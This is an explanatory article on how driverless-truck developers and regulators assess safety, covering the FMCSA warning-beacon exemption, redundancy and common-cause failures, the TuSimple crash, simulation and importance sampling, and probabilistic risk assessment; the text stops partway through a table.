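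Aurora ran the second study on Interstate 45 in Texas, where sensors on a parked truck recorded how more than 7,000 passing vehicles behaved. Slightly more drivers responded to the beacons overall, but fewer did in five of the eight combinations of road shape and lighting. The beacons were on for only about 64 minutes in total. Neither study included a parked truck with no warning device, so drivers might have been reacting to the truck itself.

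FMCSA also noted that the beacons sit at the front of the truck. With a 53-foot trailer, they are more than 150 feet farther from approaching traffic than a triangle placed 100 feet behind the truck, so they must be visible from farther away to give drivers the same warning.

Aurora sued over the refusal, then dropped the case in 2025 after FMCSA granted a temporary waiver. Aurora applied again with the same two studies and a record of its operations under the waiver. FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation; Application for Exemption* (2026) summarises that record. Between October 2025 and January 2026, 34 trucks drove more than 500,000 miles and used their beacons for nearly 10 hours. Aurora reported no beacon faults and no collisions with its stopped trucks. The mileage presumably includes supervised driving, because Aurora's driverless total in January was only a little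 over 250,000 miles.

The ten hours of beacon use in the waiver record are too few to show that beacons work as well as triangles. By the rule of three, they put the upper bound on the collision rate at one every 3.3 hours of use, though the true rate is surely far lower. If a fleet of 1,000 trucks drove 225 million miles a year and stopped as often as these 34 did, its beacons would be on for about 4,500 hours a year.

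FMCSA nevertheless granted a five-year exemption on 7 October 2026. It covers Aurora and any other qualifying operator that notifies the agency, and Kodiak plans to use it. Garner-Bunch lists the conditions in *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles with flashing beacons* (2026). The beacons must come on within five minutes, the ordinary hazard lights must stay on, and operators must report within five days any crash that happens when the beacons are required.

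FMCSA acknowledged that beacons may not work as expected if a truck is lying on its side, but said that triangles also fall over, and that drivers sometimes misplace them or are too badly hurt to put them out. According to Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* (2026), the agency said it had no data suggesting that beacons fail more often than triangles. The absence of such data is weak support for a finding that beacons are probably at least as safe as triangles, because hardly anyone has collected any.

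The better argument for beacons is that they can start flashing as soon as the truck stops, while triangles may take ten minutes to set out. Beacons also don't require anyone to walk along a dark shoulder.

The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers, objected that the studies cover too few curves, hills, weather conditions and trailer types. Land Line's *OOIDA pokes holes in driverless truck exemption request* (2026) also quotes a commenter, Michael Eaton, who argued that triangles are useful mainly for their "advance warning distance". According to Land Line, the Truck Safety Coalition told FMCSA that granting the exemption would be "regulatory malpractice". Kostas Giannoulias, a cargo-van driver, had already challenged the earlier waivers in a federal appeals court. On 5 October, the court declined to suspend them while it considered his case.

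The critics are right about the evidence, even if beacons turn out to work well. A better study would be cheap. Aurora could park trucks on straight roads, sharp curves and hills, with beacons, with triangles and with neither, and record passing traffic for weeks instead of minutes.

The drivers' association also argued that road users need "a reliable option when more complex systems fail". An electrical fault might both stop the truck and switch off its beacons, whereas a reflective triangle needs no power. The companies told FMCSA in 2023 that beacons should draw on two power supplies to prevent this. When the agency refused their request in 2024, it said the companies had supplied no evidence of how they would deal with electrical failure.

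### What a backup is worth

Engineers call an event that disables both a component and its backup a common-cause failure. A short calculation shows why it matters so much. Suppose a truck has two steering channels, each with its own motor, computer and power supply, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is

1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10 billion

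Now suppose 1% of failures have a cause that disables both channels. A shared failure then happens once in 10 million hours, which makes double failures a thousand times more frequent. At 65 mph, 10 million hours is 650 million miles, so the rate is about 0.15 double failures per 100 million miles.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Hours between double failures | Double failures per 100 million miles at 65 mph |
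|---|---|---|
| None | 10 billion | 0.00015 |
| 0.1% | About 100 million | 0.015 |
| 1% | About 10 million | 0.15 |
| 10% | About 1 million | 1.5 |

If every double failure caused a fatal crash, the rate in the 1% row would be about a sixth of the interstate benchmark of 0.98 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. The rate in the 10% row would exceed the benchmark even if the truck made no driving errors. Adding a third identical channel would barely help, because an event that disables two channels may well disable the third.

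One ordinary cause can disable both redundant channels. Both may use connectors from the same faulty batch, or their cables may run through the same part of the frame, where one piece of tyre tread can cut them. Road salt can cover every lens at once. Two computers running the same software can make the same mistake at the same moment, even if their hardware is separate. A developer can reduce these risks by physically separating the parts and using different designs, though two programming teams may still misunderstand a requirement in the same way.

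To show that the common-cause share is as low as 1%, a developer would need to see about 300 channel failures, by the rule of three, none of which disabled both channels. Two channels that each fail once in 100,000 hours would take 15 million hours to produce that many failures, or nearly a billion miles at 65 mph. The developer therefore has to rely on component tests, failures recorded in similar equipment and a careful search for shared parts.

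A backup that has failed unnoticed is almost as dangerous. If engineers check the second steering channel only once every 1,000 hours, there is about a 0.5% chance at any moment that it has already failed. The main channel will then fail with no working backup about once in 20 million hours. Checking the backup before every four-hour trip reduces that to about once in 5 billion hours.

Using the same numbers, the truck can decide whether to keep driving after one channel fails. It should stop soon unless it can rule out a common cause. There is a 1 in 100 chance that the first failure had one, and water in a cabinet or rising heat might take several minutes to reach the second channel. If failures are independent, the second channel has only a 1 in 50,000 chance of failing during the next two hours, so driving on to a terminal looks reasonable.

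### Breaking things on purpose

Serious faults are too rare for a developer to wait for them on the road, so engineers cause faults deliberately and check whether the truck responds safely. This method, called fault injection, doesn't measure how often faults happen.

Engineers can do most of this work on a bench, with the truck's real computers and wiring connected to a simulated vehicle. They can cut a wire, delay a message or freeze a processor at an exact moment, then repeat the test overnight. If each test takes a minute, a bench can run 3,000 in about two days. If the truck mishandles none of those 3,000 faults, the upper bound on the share it would mishandle in service is 1 in 1,000, provided the tests are independent and the faults resemble those that occur in service.

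Even that may not be enough. A truck that has one such fault every 1,000 hours and mishandles 1 in 1,000 of them would mishandle about 1.5 faults per 100 million miles. Whether that is tolerable depends on how many of those lead to a crash.

The number of fault combinations quickly becomes unmanageable. Testing 200 faults in 50 driving situations takes 10,000 tests, or about a week on one bench. Testing every pair of those faults in the same situations takes almost a million tests, or nearly two years. Engineers therefore have to choose the pairs they think are most likely to occur together, and they will probably leave out pairs linked by a common cause they have overlooked.

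A bench also depends on its model of the truck. It can show that the computer detects a burst front tyre, but the model may be wrong about how hard the tyre pulls a loaded rig to one side. Engineers need to check that on a closed track, with full loads, wet surfaces and real brake faults. They can do much less on public roads, where disabling a brake circuit would endanger other drivers. With a safety driver ready, they might tell the software that a healthy sensor has failed and see how the truck finds a gap in traffic and reaches the shoulder.

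ISO 26262, the main international standard for malfunctions in road vehicles' electrical and electronic systems, helps engineers decide which faults need the most protection. It has covered heavy trucks since its second edition in 2018. Engineers list the hazards that a malfunction could cause, such as a sudden turn at speed. They rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt people, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could do so, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. The most serious combinations receive level D, which has the strictest requirements for design and testing.

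Removing the driver affects the controllability rating. An engineer can treat a mild steering fault as controllable if a person is holding the wheel, but not if the cab is empty, so a developer can't simply reuse the ratings from a conventional truck.

For a level D hazard, the usual target is less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours. At 65 mph, that is about 0.015 failures per 100 million miles. Ten such hazards, each at the limit, would total 0.15, the same as the steering example with a 1% common-cause share. These targets don't cover software errors, for which the standard relies on disciplined design, review and testing. It also calls for engineers to look for common causes, and recommends fault injection to check that protective features work.

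### The TuSimple crash

On 6 April 2022, an autonomous truck from TuSimple, then one of the leading developers of the technology, hit a concrete barrier on Interstate 10 in Tucson, Arizona. A safety driver and a test engineer were aboard, and nobody was hurt. Four months earlier, the company had sent a truck 80 miles across Arizona with nobody in it.

The Wall Street Journal's *Self-Driving Truck Accident Draws Attention to Safety at TuSimple* (2022) described an internal company report on the cause of the accident. Someone in the cab had tried to engage the automated driving system without rebooting it properly. The system then carried out a left-turn command that was two and a half minutes old, and the truck veered left across the highway. At 65 mph, a truck covers about 2.7 miles in that time, so the command was meant for a stretch of road far behind it.

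TuSimple told NHTSA that the crew should not have tried to engage the computer, which had not been initialised. The company called the event "a failed attempt to engage the system as a result of human error", according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Looks into TuSimple Accident* (2022). It said the safety driver had regained control and limited the damage to a scuffed tyre and a radar unit.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, including Koopman, disputed that explanation. They told the Journal that the system should never have let anyone engage it in that state, should have rejected commands even a few hundredths of a second old, and should not have allowed such a sharp turn at 65 mph. Their account is more convincing because people press buttons at the wrong time, and a system that lets one such mistake cause a swerve across a freeway has a design fault.

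TuSimple later accepted that its computer system and the safety driver shared responsibility, as FreightWaves' *Feds close probe into TuSimple autonomous truck crash* reported. It had grounded its fleet and changed the system so that nobody could engage it before it was fully working. FMCSA investigated and closed the case without penalties, and NHTSA did not open an investigation, according to a statement by TuSimple (2023). These outcomes don't show that either agency found the original design safe.

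Road testing had not exposed the flaw before the crash, which TuSimple said was the first for which it was responsible in 7.2 million miles of testing. The crash required an attempt to engage an uninitialised computer at speed while an old command was still in its memory, and ordinary driving seldom produces that combination.

A bench test could have produced this failure in minutes. Engineers would have set the simulated truck moving at 65 mph, left a sharp steering command in memory, interrupted the computer's start-up and pressed the button to engage the system. The system should have refused to engage, but that would have shown only that one safeguard worked. To test the others, the engineers would have needed to switch off the first check and see whether the steering controller rejected the old command, then disable that check and see whether a limit on steering at high speed prevented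 the swerve.

They would also have needed to test whether the safety driver could take back control. People familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal that TuSimple's safety drivers had complained that turning the steering wheel did not always switch the system off, and that managers had dismissed their concerns. TuSimple said that it actively reviewed risks raised by its employees.

Removing the crew prevents this particular crew mistake, but not the software error behind it. If a driverless truck's backup computer restarts during a trip and takes over with an old command in its memory, the truck could swerve in the same way, with nobody there to turn the wheel back.

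## How much can simulation stand in for road miles?

The bench test that could have exposed TuSimple's steering fault needed a simulated truck but hardly any simulated traffic. To estimate how often a truck will crash, a developer also has to simulate the road and everyone on it. Waabi claims that its simulator is accurate enough to prove its driverless trucks safe without running them for miles on real roads, according to TTNews' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*. If so, a developer could simulate the missing hundreds of millions of miles. But the simulation must match reality in the rare situations that cause severe crashes as well as in ordinary driving.

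### Four ways to simulate a drive

| Method | What the computer works out | What engineers have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Log replay | How new software would have driven through a recorded scene | Everyone else would have done exactly what they did |
| Varied recording | How the software handles the same scene with other speeds, gaps or weather | The versions are realistic and include the ones that matter |
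| Synthetic scenario | How it handles a scene that engineers designed or a traffic model generated | The scenes are the right ones, and simulated road users behave like people |
| Closed-loop sensor simulation | What the truck's sensors would pick up as it moves and others respond | Artificial sensor data causes the same errors as real data |

Kodiak describes a vehicle on Interstate 45 that suddenly pulled over from the middle lane and stopped on the shoulder. Kodiak's truck moved over to give it more room, but somewhat late. Engineers can use a log replay to check whether newer software moves over sooner.

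If the truck leaves its recorded path during a log replay, a car in the next lane may run into the trailer, because that car repeats its own recorded path whatever the truck does. The recorded camera images also still show the road from the truck's original position. Log replay is therefore most reliable while the truck stays close to its original path. Because recorded cars don't react to the truck, replays of safety-driver takeovers also need a model of how other drivers would respond.

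Engineers can get more tests from a recording by changing it. Aurora's *Preventing Fatal Collisions* (2024) describes making thousands of versions of a single scene, with different speeds, weather and road layouts. Ten thousand versions of one merge are good evidence about similar merges but add almost nothing about an overturned trailer, so a large total of simulated scenarios can overstate how much a developer has tested.

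Beuse (2023) explains in *Preventing fatal collisions* that Aurora bases its synthetic scenarios on NHTSA's list of police-reported crash types. The company builds thousands of variations on the crashes that could occur between Dallas and Houston. These scenarios cover events that its trucks have never encountered, but the list comes from crashes involving human drivers, so engineers have to add the mistakes that only software makes.

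Many simulations leave out the sensors and give the planning software a list of objects with their positions. In some of Aurora's videos, other vehicles are plain blue boxes and pedestrians are pink ones. Such a test shows how the truck would respond to a pedestrian it has detected, but not whether it would detect one.

Closed-loop sensor simulation is meant to test both perception and driving decisions. Waabi uses lidar returns and camera images to reconstruct the shape, appearance and material of real objects and backgrounds. Its simulator then generates what the sensors would record from wherever the truck goes next. Engineers can combine this with any of the other methods, but every added model is another way the simulation can differ from the road.

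### Why plain simulation takes too long

The obvious way to estimate a crash rate is to simulate ordinary traffic and count the crashes. Let P be the probability of a crash in each mile. In n miles, the average number of crashes is nP, and chance typically moves the count up or down by about √(nP). As a share of the count, the typical error is

√(nP)/(nP) = 1/√(nP)

For an error of 10%, nP has to be 100, so the developer needs

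n = 100/P

If P is 1 in 100 million, close to the interstate benchmark for fatal crashes, estimating it this way takes 10 billion simulated miles. Even then, the estimate has about a one-in-three chance of being off by more than 10%. Greater precision takes many samples even when the event is much more common. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) calculates that estimating a probability of 1 in 1,000 to within 1% takes 10 million samples.

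Simulating 10 billion miles at 65 mph in real time would take 10,000 computers about 21 months, and the developer would have to start again with the next software release. If the developer only wanted an upper bound on the crash rate that matched the benchmark, 306 million crash-free miles would be enough, which would take about 20 days on the same computers. But that bound would show little about how much safer the truck was, and nearly all the computing would go on uneventful driving.

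### Making danger common, then correcting for it

Importance sampling avoids most of that waste. The simulator generates dangerous situations much more often than they occur on the road, and the analyst gives each crash less weight to compensate.

Let p(x) be the probability that real traffic produces situation x, and C(x) the chance that the truck crashes in it. The overall crash probability is the sum over all situations:

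P = Σ C(x) × p(x)

Now suppose the simulator draws situations with a different probability, q(x). Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the total unchanged:

P = Σ C(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × q(x)

So if the analyst draws n situations from q, and counts each crash as p(x)/q(x) of a crash instead of one, the average still comes out at P:

P ≈ (1/n) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over the runs that crashed

In an invented example, 1 in 10,000 vehicles that merge in front of a truck leaves a dangerously small gap. The truck hits 1% of those vehicles and none of the others, so the crash probability is 1 in a million merges. Plain simulation would need 100 million merges to estimate that probability to within 10%.

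The developer instead makes half of the simulated merges tight. In 20,000 runs, about 10,000 are tight and about 100 end in a crash. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimate is

100 × 0.0002/20,000 = 1 in a million

This is the right answer, with the same typical error of 10%, from one five-thousandth of the runs.

Suppose, however, that tight merges really make up 1 in 2,000. The true crash probability is then five times as high, but the simulation still produces about 100 crashes, and the developer still calculates 1 in a million with an error of 10%. More runs would reduce the calculated error but leave the estimate at about a fifth of the true probability.

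Omitting a hazard from the simulator similarly distorts the crash estimate. Suppose 1 in 20,000 merging vehicles tows an unlit trailer, and the truck hits a tenth of these trailers. That adds 5 crashes per million merges, raising the true rate from 1 to 6. If the simulator never generates an unlit trailer, the estimate stays at 1. To avoid this, q(x), the simulator's probability of generating situation x, has to be above zero for every situation that can both occur and end in a crash.

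Including the trailers may not be enough. If they appear in the merges that are not tight only as often as they do in real traffic, 20,000 runs will include a trailer crash only about 5% of the time. The other 95% of the time, the developer again calculates about 1 in a million. When there is a trailer crash, its weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 101 in a million. The estimates average out to the correct value over many repetitions, but nearly all of them are far too low, and their error bars don't show it. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) calls this kind of dangerous underestimate extremely hard to detect. Its own method needed 43 times fewer samples than plain simulation to reach a 10% error, and over 600 times fewer when tested on traffic-sign recognition.

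A developer still needs road miles to estimate p(x), but often far fewer. If a truck meets one merging vehicle every two miles and one merge in 10,000 is tight, it will encounter about 100 tight merges in 2 million miles, enough to estimate their frequency to within 10%. Measuring the crash rate directly would take about 200 million miles. But for a hazard that occurs once every 10 million miles, estimating its frequency with the same precision takes a billion miles. Importance sampling therefore helps most when the dangerous situation is fairly common and the crash itself is rare.

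The same correction could make some road tests more informative. ISO 21448 suggests choosing test routes with more critical situations, and *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) points out that importance sampling could quantify the benefit. If a company sent supervised trucks through work zones 20 times as often as in normal service, it could count each failure there as one-twentieth of a failure. It would need to know how often its trucks encounter each kind of work zone in normal service.

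### From Michigan's test track to 2026

A merge involves one dangerous choice by one driver, but in continuous traffic many drivers make choices several times a second. The weight for a whole trip is the product of p/q over all those choices, and such a long product can vary too much for the estimate to be useful.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) found a way to limit this in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature*. The University of Michigan team built simulated traffic from records of real driving. At dangerous moments, a neural network set the probability that one nearby vehicle would make a hostile move, such as cutting in. All other vehicles drove normally, so nearly all the ratios in the product were 1.

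Training such a network is hard because it learns nothing from moments without danger, which make up most of traffic. The team removed those moments and joined the rest, which is what "dense" refers to. In one highway experiment, this discarded 99.3% of the time steps. The network then learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data made no progress.

The main experiment used a 400-metre stretch of two-lane highway. The test vehicle crashed about once in 6.3 million runs in ordinary simulated traffic and about once in 310 runs in the hostile traffic. After weighting, the two crash-rate estimates agreed. To get within 30% of the true rate, the team needed about 190 million ordinary runs but only 91,000 hostile ones, a speed-up of about 2,100 times. For 25-kilometre trips, the speed-up was about 940 times. These figures don't count the runs used to train the network, but the same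 network also worked on a second vehicle model without retraining.

The team also tested a real car on a 4-kilometre highway track. The car ran Autoware, an open-source automated driving system, and the researchers fed it virtual traffic as it drove. Estimating its crash rate took 156 tests, compared with a calculated 25 million to reach the same precision in ordinary traffic.

These results are good evidence that the weighting works, but much weaker evidence that the crash rate was realistic, because the hostile and ordinary traffic used the same model of how people drive. If that model made tight merges too rare, both estimates would be too low and would still agree. The team also concentrated on moving vehicles and road layout, leaving weather and temporary changes such as roadworks for later. The test would therefore not have covered the closures that Waymo's cars couldn't handle.

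*TeraSim* (2025) later extended the method. It ran Autoware's planning software through about 6,000 simulated drives and estimated 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 2,000 times the human rate. The software received the exact position of every object, so none of those crashes came from faulty perception. Its crash rate was also easier to estimate than that of a highway truck ready for launch, which should crash thousands of times less often. Because the planner crashed once every 240 miles, 24,000 miles of plain simulation would have been enough to estimate its rate by the 100/P formula.

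*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) addresses the risk of missing a hazard. Its method must predict which moves are dangerous before the tested vehicle reacts, and the prediction may be wrong. It therefore mixes ordinary driving into the hostile vehicle's behaviour. If a share ε of the choices comes from ordinary driving, q is always at least ε × p, so no single choice can have a weight above 1/ε, which is 10 when ε is 0.1. Several such weights can still multiply over a long trip. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, also address long sequences, by letting q depend on the situation at each moment. They got more accurate estimates than older methods on four test systems.

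The simulated drivers may be the weakest part of a simulation. A program rewarded for causing crashes can make a car swerve in ways people rarely do. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents CrashSim, which looks up real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated drivers. It follows a crash from a driver's first intention, through noticing the risk and reacting to it, to the collision. That should make the hostile moves more believable, though records of human crashes are still little help in predicting how people will respond to a truck that behaves strangely.

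### Searching for a crash

A simulator doesn't have to reproduce how often situations occur on real roads if a developer only wants to find faults to fix. Stanford AI Lab distinguishes finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. Adversarial search, in which a program searches for conditions that make the truck crash, can do the first two well without showing how likely the truck is to fail.

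*Adaptive Stress Testing*, by Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, describes a search for the most likely path to a failure. A learning program adds small disturbances to a simulation, such as errors in where the truck's software places another car. Each step adds the logarithm of the disturbance's probability to the program's score, so less likely disturbances lower the score more. A run that ends without a crash also loses points, and loses more the farther the truck stayed from other vehicles. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among the runs that crash, the one with the most probable sequence of disturbances scores highest.

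*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) used simulation to search for failures in a commercial truck planner. The team came from Stanford and Torc Robotics, a truck developer that helped fund the work. In the simulated scenario, a vehicle cut in front of the truck on a highway while the program distorted the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The typical error grew with distance, to about 2 metres along the road for a vehicle 50 metres ahead.

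The researchers also tested diffusion-based failure sampling. It starts with 500 random sequences of errors and keeps the 30% that bring the truck closest to the other vehicle. It then trains a generative model on those sequences, draws new ones from the model and repeats the process.

| Method | Simulated cut-ins | Share that ended in a collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
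| Plain simulation | 2,000 | 0% | None found |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | 3.1% | $0.52 |

The first row is the most useful for estimating the truck's crash probability, though none of these percentages is itself the crash rate. With no collisions in 2,000 runs, the upper bound is about 1 in 670 cut-ins, assuming the error model is right. The 94.6% measures how well the program had learned to cause collisions, which it did mostly by repeating similar patterns of error that were extremely improbable under the researchers' own model. The diffusion method found fewer collisions, but they were more varied and far more likely to happen.

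That model was a performance requirement for the sensors, not a measurement of real ones. Warner and colleagues reasoned that sensors meeting the requirement should do at least as well on the road. That reasoning is sensible for errors in position, but the model leaves out cases where the truck fails to detect the vehicle at all. The researchers did not test whether the failures also occur outside the simulator.

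They examined nine collisions from the diffusion method and judged four unavoidable, because the truck would have had to brake harder than 7 metres per second squared. They blamed the planner for the other five. Their threshold is about 23 feet per second squared, well above the average of 15.5 that the federal standard requires of a loaded tractor, so a truck that only just met the standard might not have avoided all five. Engineers need to make this distinction before they change any software, because a better planner can't prevent a collision if avoiding it takes more braking than the truck has.

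Kodiak has its own search program, BreakPoint, which Awan reported on in June (*Kodiak advances autonomous driving safety validation with two new AI tools*, 2026). In Kodiak's own account, *Quantifying Safety Knowns and Unknowns*, Smith says BreakPoint adds realistic, time-varying errors to the signals inside the automated driving system and steers its search towards collisions. The results feed into Kodiak's probabilistic risk assessment.

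BreakPoint found that the perception software could misjudge the speed of stalled vehicles. The error appeared in Kodiak's industrial operating domain, not its highway one, but it would be dangerous on an interstate. Suppose a truck at 65 mph approaches a stalled car and its software calculates that the car is moving at 20 mph. At the federal test's braking rate of 15.5 feet per second squared, the truck would need a gap of only about 140 feet to slow to the car's supposed speed without hitting it. It actually needs 293 feet to stop. If it starts braking only when the gap is 140 feet, it hits the car at about 47 mph.

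Smith writes that BreakPoint discovered the stalled-vehicle error in minutes, and estimates that it would take tens of thousands of miles of real driving to occur once. If the error occurred every 50,000 miles, it would occur 2,000 times in 100 million miles, the distance in which human-driven trucks on interstates have about one fatal crash. At that rate, it would have occurred about 70 times in Kodiak's 3.5 million supervised highway miles. The example therefore shows that BreakPoint can find moderately rare faults quickly, but leaves open whether it can find the much rarer ones that road testing would miss.

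A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) notes that a search may settle on a single way of failing, whereas estimating the failure rate efficiently usually requires covering several. If engineers fix that one and the search then finds no more collisions, the truck may now be safe, or the search may be poor at finding the remaining faults. A developer can check by planting known faults in the truck's software and counting how many the search finds.

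### Replaying fatal crashes

Simulation can also focus on danger by recreating fatal crashes and replacing one of the drivers with the automated driving system. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) did this for Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo ran its taxis, in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*.

They identified all 107 fatal crashes there from 2008 to 2017 and kept 72. The other 35 had no suitable passenger vehicle among the first two parties, took place on roads with speed limits above 45 mph, or didn't fit Waymo's maps. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes without knowing who would use the results.

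The Waymo team then replaced one driver at a time. The team timed each run so that the two vehicles would collide if neither reacted. Otherwise, a car that obeyed the speed limit might reach the crash site too late to be hit, and the run would not test its ability to avoid a collision. The other driver took no avoiding action, even if the real one had, which made most tests harder.

| Driver that Waymo replaced | Simulations | Collision avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
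|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one whose unexpected move began the crash | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| The one who had to respond | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

The perfect score in the first row is weak evidence of skill, because many of those drivers had drifted out of their lane, lost control or run a red light, and an automated driving system can avoid such crashes by not making the same mistakes. The second row is a better test. In all three unchanged collisions, another vehicle hit the simulated Waymo from behind. In the four less severe ones, another driver turned left across its path. In one of these, the impact speed fell from 51 to 29 mph and the estimated risk of serious injury fell from 29% to 12%.

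Beating drivers who had just been in a fatal crash is a low standard, because some of them were presumably drunk or distracted. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) set a higher one in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, comparing Waymo's system with a model of a sober driver who is always watching the hazard. In 16 reconstructed conflicts started by someone else, Waymo's system prevented 12 collisions and the model driver prevented 10. The system reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, and the model driver reduced it by 84%. These results are encouraging, but a lead of two collisions in 16 could easily change in a larger sample.

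Aurora has made a similar claim about trucks. Its safety team examined fatal crashes involving human-driven Class 8 trucks on the Dallas–Houston route from 2018 to 2022. Beuse reports 29 instances in which an Aurora truck could have replaced the vehicle that started the crash, and says Aurora's system would have prevented the collision in all of them. Aurora's article gives no equivalent figure for the harder task of responding to someone else's mistake.

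Even if the simulations are accurate, a system that prevented all 29 crashes could still fail to prevent up to about 10% of such crashes. Aurora also simulated variations of each crash. These make it less likely that the system succeeded only because of one lucky detail, but they don't count as thousands of independent cases.

In 2024, Aurora simulated 14 more fatal crashes that had occurred on Interstate 5 in Sacramento County, California, and concluded that its system "would not have caused any" of them. That is a weaker claim than saying it would have prevented them all, because a truck can be hit in a crash it did nothing to cause. Aurora also states that the simulated scenes may differ in detail from the originals. It made one scene harder by having its truck merge from a ramp while avoiding a person beside a disabled vehicle.

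Simulated crashes depend on what investigators wrote down. Police reports rarely record all the nearby traffic, so most of it was missing from Waymo's 2021 simulations, and a simulated car could swerve into a lane that was occupied in the real crash. The simulated sensors also performed at their average level, but a serious failure might happen on a rare occasion when they perform much worse.

These studies also can't show the new crashes that an automated driving system would cause. In a hypothetical example, human drivers have 100 fatal crashes on a road network, and the system avoids 90 of them when engineers reconstruct all 100 in simulation. If the system would also cause 95 fatal crashes in situations that human drivers handle easily, the total would rise to 105. The study would still report a 90% reduction because it includes only crashes that human drivers had.

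TuSimple's swerve was a crash of this kind, since no human driver would act on a steering decision made two and a half minutes earlier. The 2021 Waymo study acknowledges this limitation and relies on hazard analysis, road tests and simulation of ordinary driving to look for crashes that the system might start. Reconstructions of fatal crashes can help show that a truck would avoid many human mistakes, but a developer needs other evidence to show that it would kill fewer people overall.

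### What a realism score measures

All these methods depend on the truck doing the same thing in simulation as it would on the road. Developers can check this by comparing overall statistics, such as how often the truck brakes hard. Urtasun (2025), who leads Waabi, argues in *Simulator realism* that matching statistics are not enough. In one example, a truck brakes hard in simulation because it falsely detects pedestrians in a crowded scene, and on a real highway because it falsely detects scraps of tyre. The hard-braking rates could match even though the simulator doesn't reproduce the real problem.

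Waabi instead compares individual drives. It records a real one, rebuilds the scene in its simulator and lets the same software release drive through it, usually for tens of seconds. It then measures how far apart the real and simulated paths are:

Realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

Waabi reported a score of 99.7%. Urtasun called it "irrefutable evidence" that the simulator faithfully replicates real driving, and told Tech Brew (2025) that a match across enough situations would prove there was "no difference between the real world and simulation". Comparing the same software in the same scene, in simulation and on the road, is a better test than comparing totals, and few developers publish anything similar. But the score averages the distance between simulated and real paths, and a crash can depend on a few feet in a single scene.

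Waabi's formula doesn't specify what the distance is relative to. If it is relative to the distance driven, 0.3% of a 20-second run at 65 mph is nearly 6 feet. That difference hardly matters if the simulated truck is 6 feet farther along an empty road, but it matters a great deal if the real truck stops 3 feet short of a stalled car, or if the difference is sideways, where a trailer has only 21 inches to spare.

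An average can also hide a few large errors. Suppose a simulator reproduces 997 out of 1,000 drives perfectly and gets the other three completely wrong, with a relative distance of 1. It would also score 99.7%. If those three are the only drives with heavy spray or debris in the lane, the simulator fails in the conditions where a developer needs it most. Waabi's published examples are routine manoeuvres, such as taking an exit or making room for merging traffic, with scores from 99.0% to 99.8%. The company could answer much of this objection by publishing its worst scores and separate results for hard braking, bad weather and near misses.

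The rarer the crash, the more accurate the simulator must be. If a truck would crash in 1 in 10,000 tight merges, a simulator that gets the outcome wrong in 1 in 1,000 can't measure that risk, because its errors outnumber the crashes. To show with 95% confidence that the simulator is wrong in fewer than 1 in 10,000 merges, the developer would need 30,000 matched pairs of real and simulated tight merges without a single disagreement. The developer can't safely collect that many pairs by letting people cut in front of 80,000-pound trucks.

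Mixed-reality testing could supply some of the pairs. Waabi drives a real truck on a real road while its simulator adds virtual vehicles to what the truck perceives, much as the Michigan team did with its car. A virtual car can cut in at any distance without anyone getting hurt, and the truck responds with its real brakes, tyres and computers. Engineers can then compare the truck's path with its path in a fully simulated run. Because the virtual car produces artificial sensor data, the comparison can't show whether the truck would fail to detect a real vehicle. To test that, the developer has to put physical objects in front of the truck, such as soft dummy cars on a closed track, and check whether the simulator reproduces the misses as well as the detections.

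## How is the evidence combined into a decision to launch?

Before launch, a developer has logs from supervised driving, results from fault tests and perhaps millions of simulated runs. A probabilistic risk assessment uses much of this to estimate a crash rate from how often each scenario occurs and how it tends to end. A safety case is a wider argument that includes this estimate and evidence on matters such as maintenance and staff training. The company's senior managers then decide whether the argument is strong enough to justify removing the safety driver.

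### Adding up the risk

The nuclear and aerospace industries pioneered probabilistic risk assessment, because they can't wait for accidents to learn how often they happen. In Kodiak's version, Smith explains, engineers estimate three things about each scenario: how often the truck encounters it, how likely a collision is when it does, and how severe the collision would be. For fatal crashes, the total over all scenarios is

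Fatal crashes per mile = Σ (encounters per mile × chance of a collision × chance that the collision kills someone)

Engineers start with broad scenarios and narrow them down to events they can count. Kodiak AI's annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*) gives the example of "static vehicle-in-lane exposures per mile", or how often a truck comes up behind a vehicle stopped in its lane.

Suppose a truck encounters a stalled vehicle once every 1,000 miles, or 100,000 times in 100 million miles. If it hits one in a million of them, it has 0.1 collisions over that distance. If one collision in five kills someone, stalled vehicles add 0.02 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, about a fiftieth of the interstate benchmark of 0.98.

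The table adds three more scenarios, also with invented figures:

| Scenario | Encounters per 100 million miles | Chance of a collision | Chance that it kills | Fatal crashes per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled vehicle in the lane | 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 5 | 0.02 |
| Car cuts in closely | 1 million | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 50 | 0.01 |
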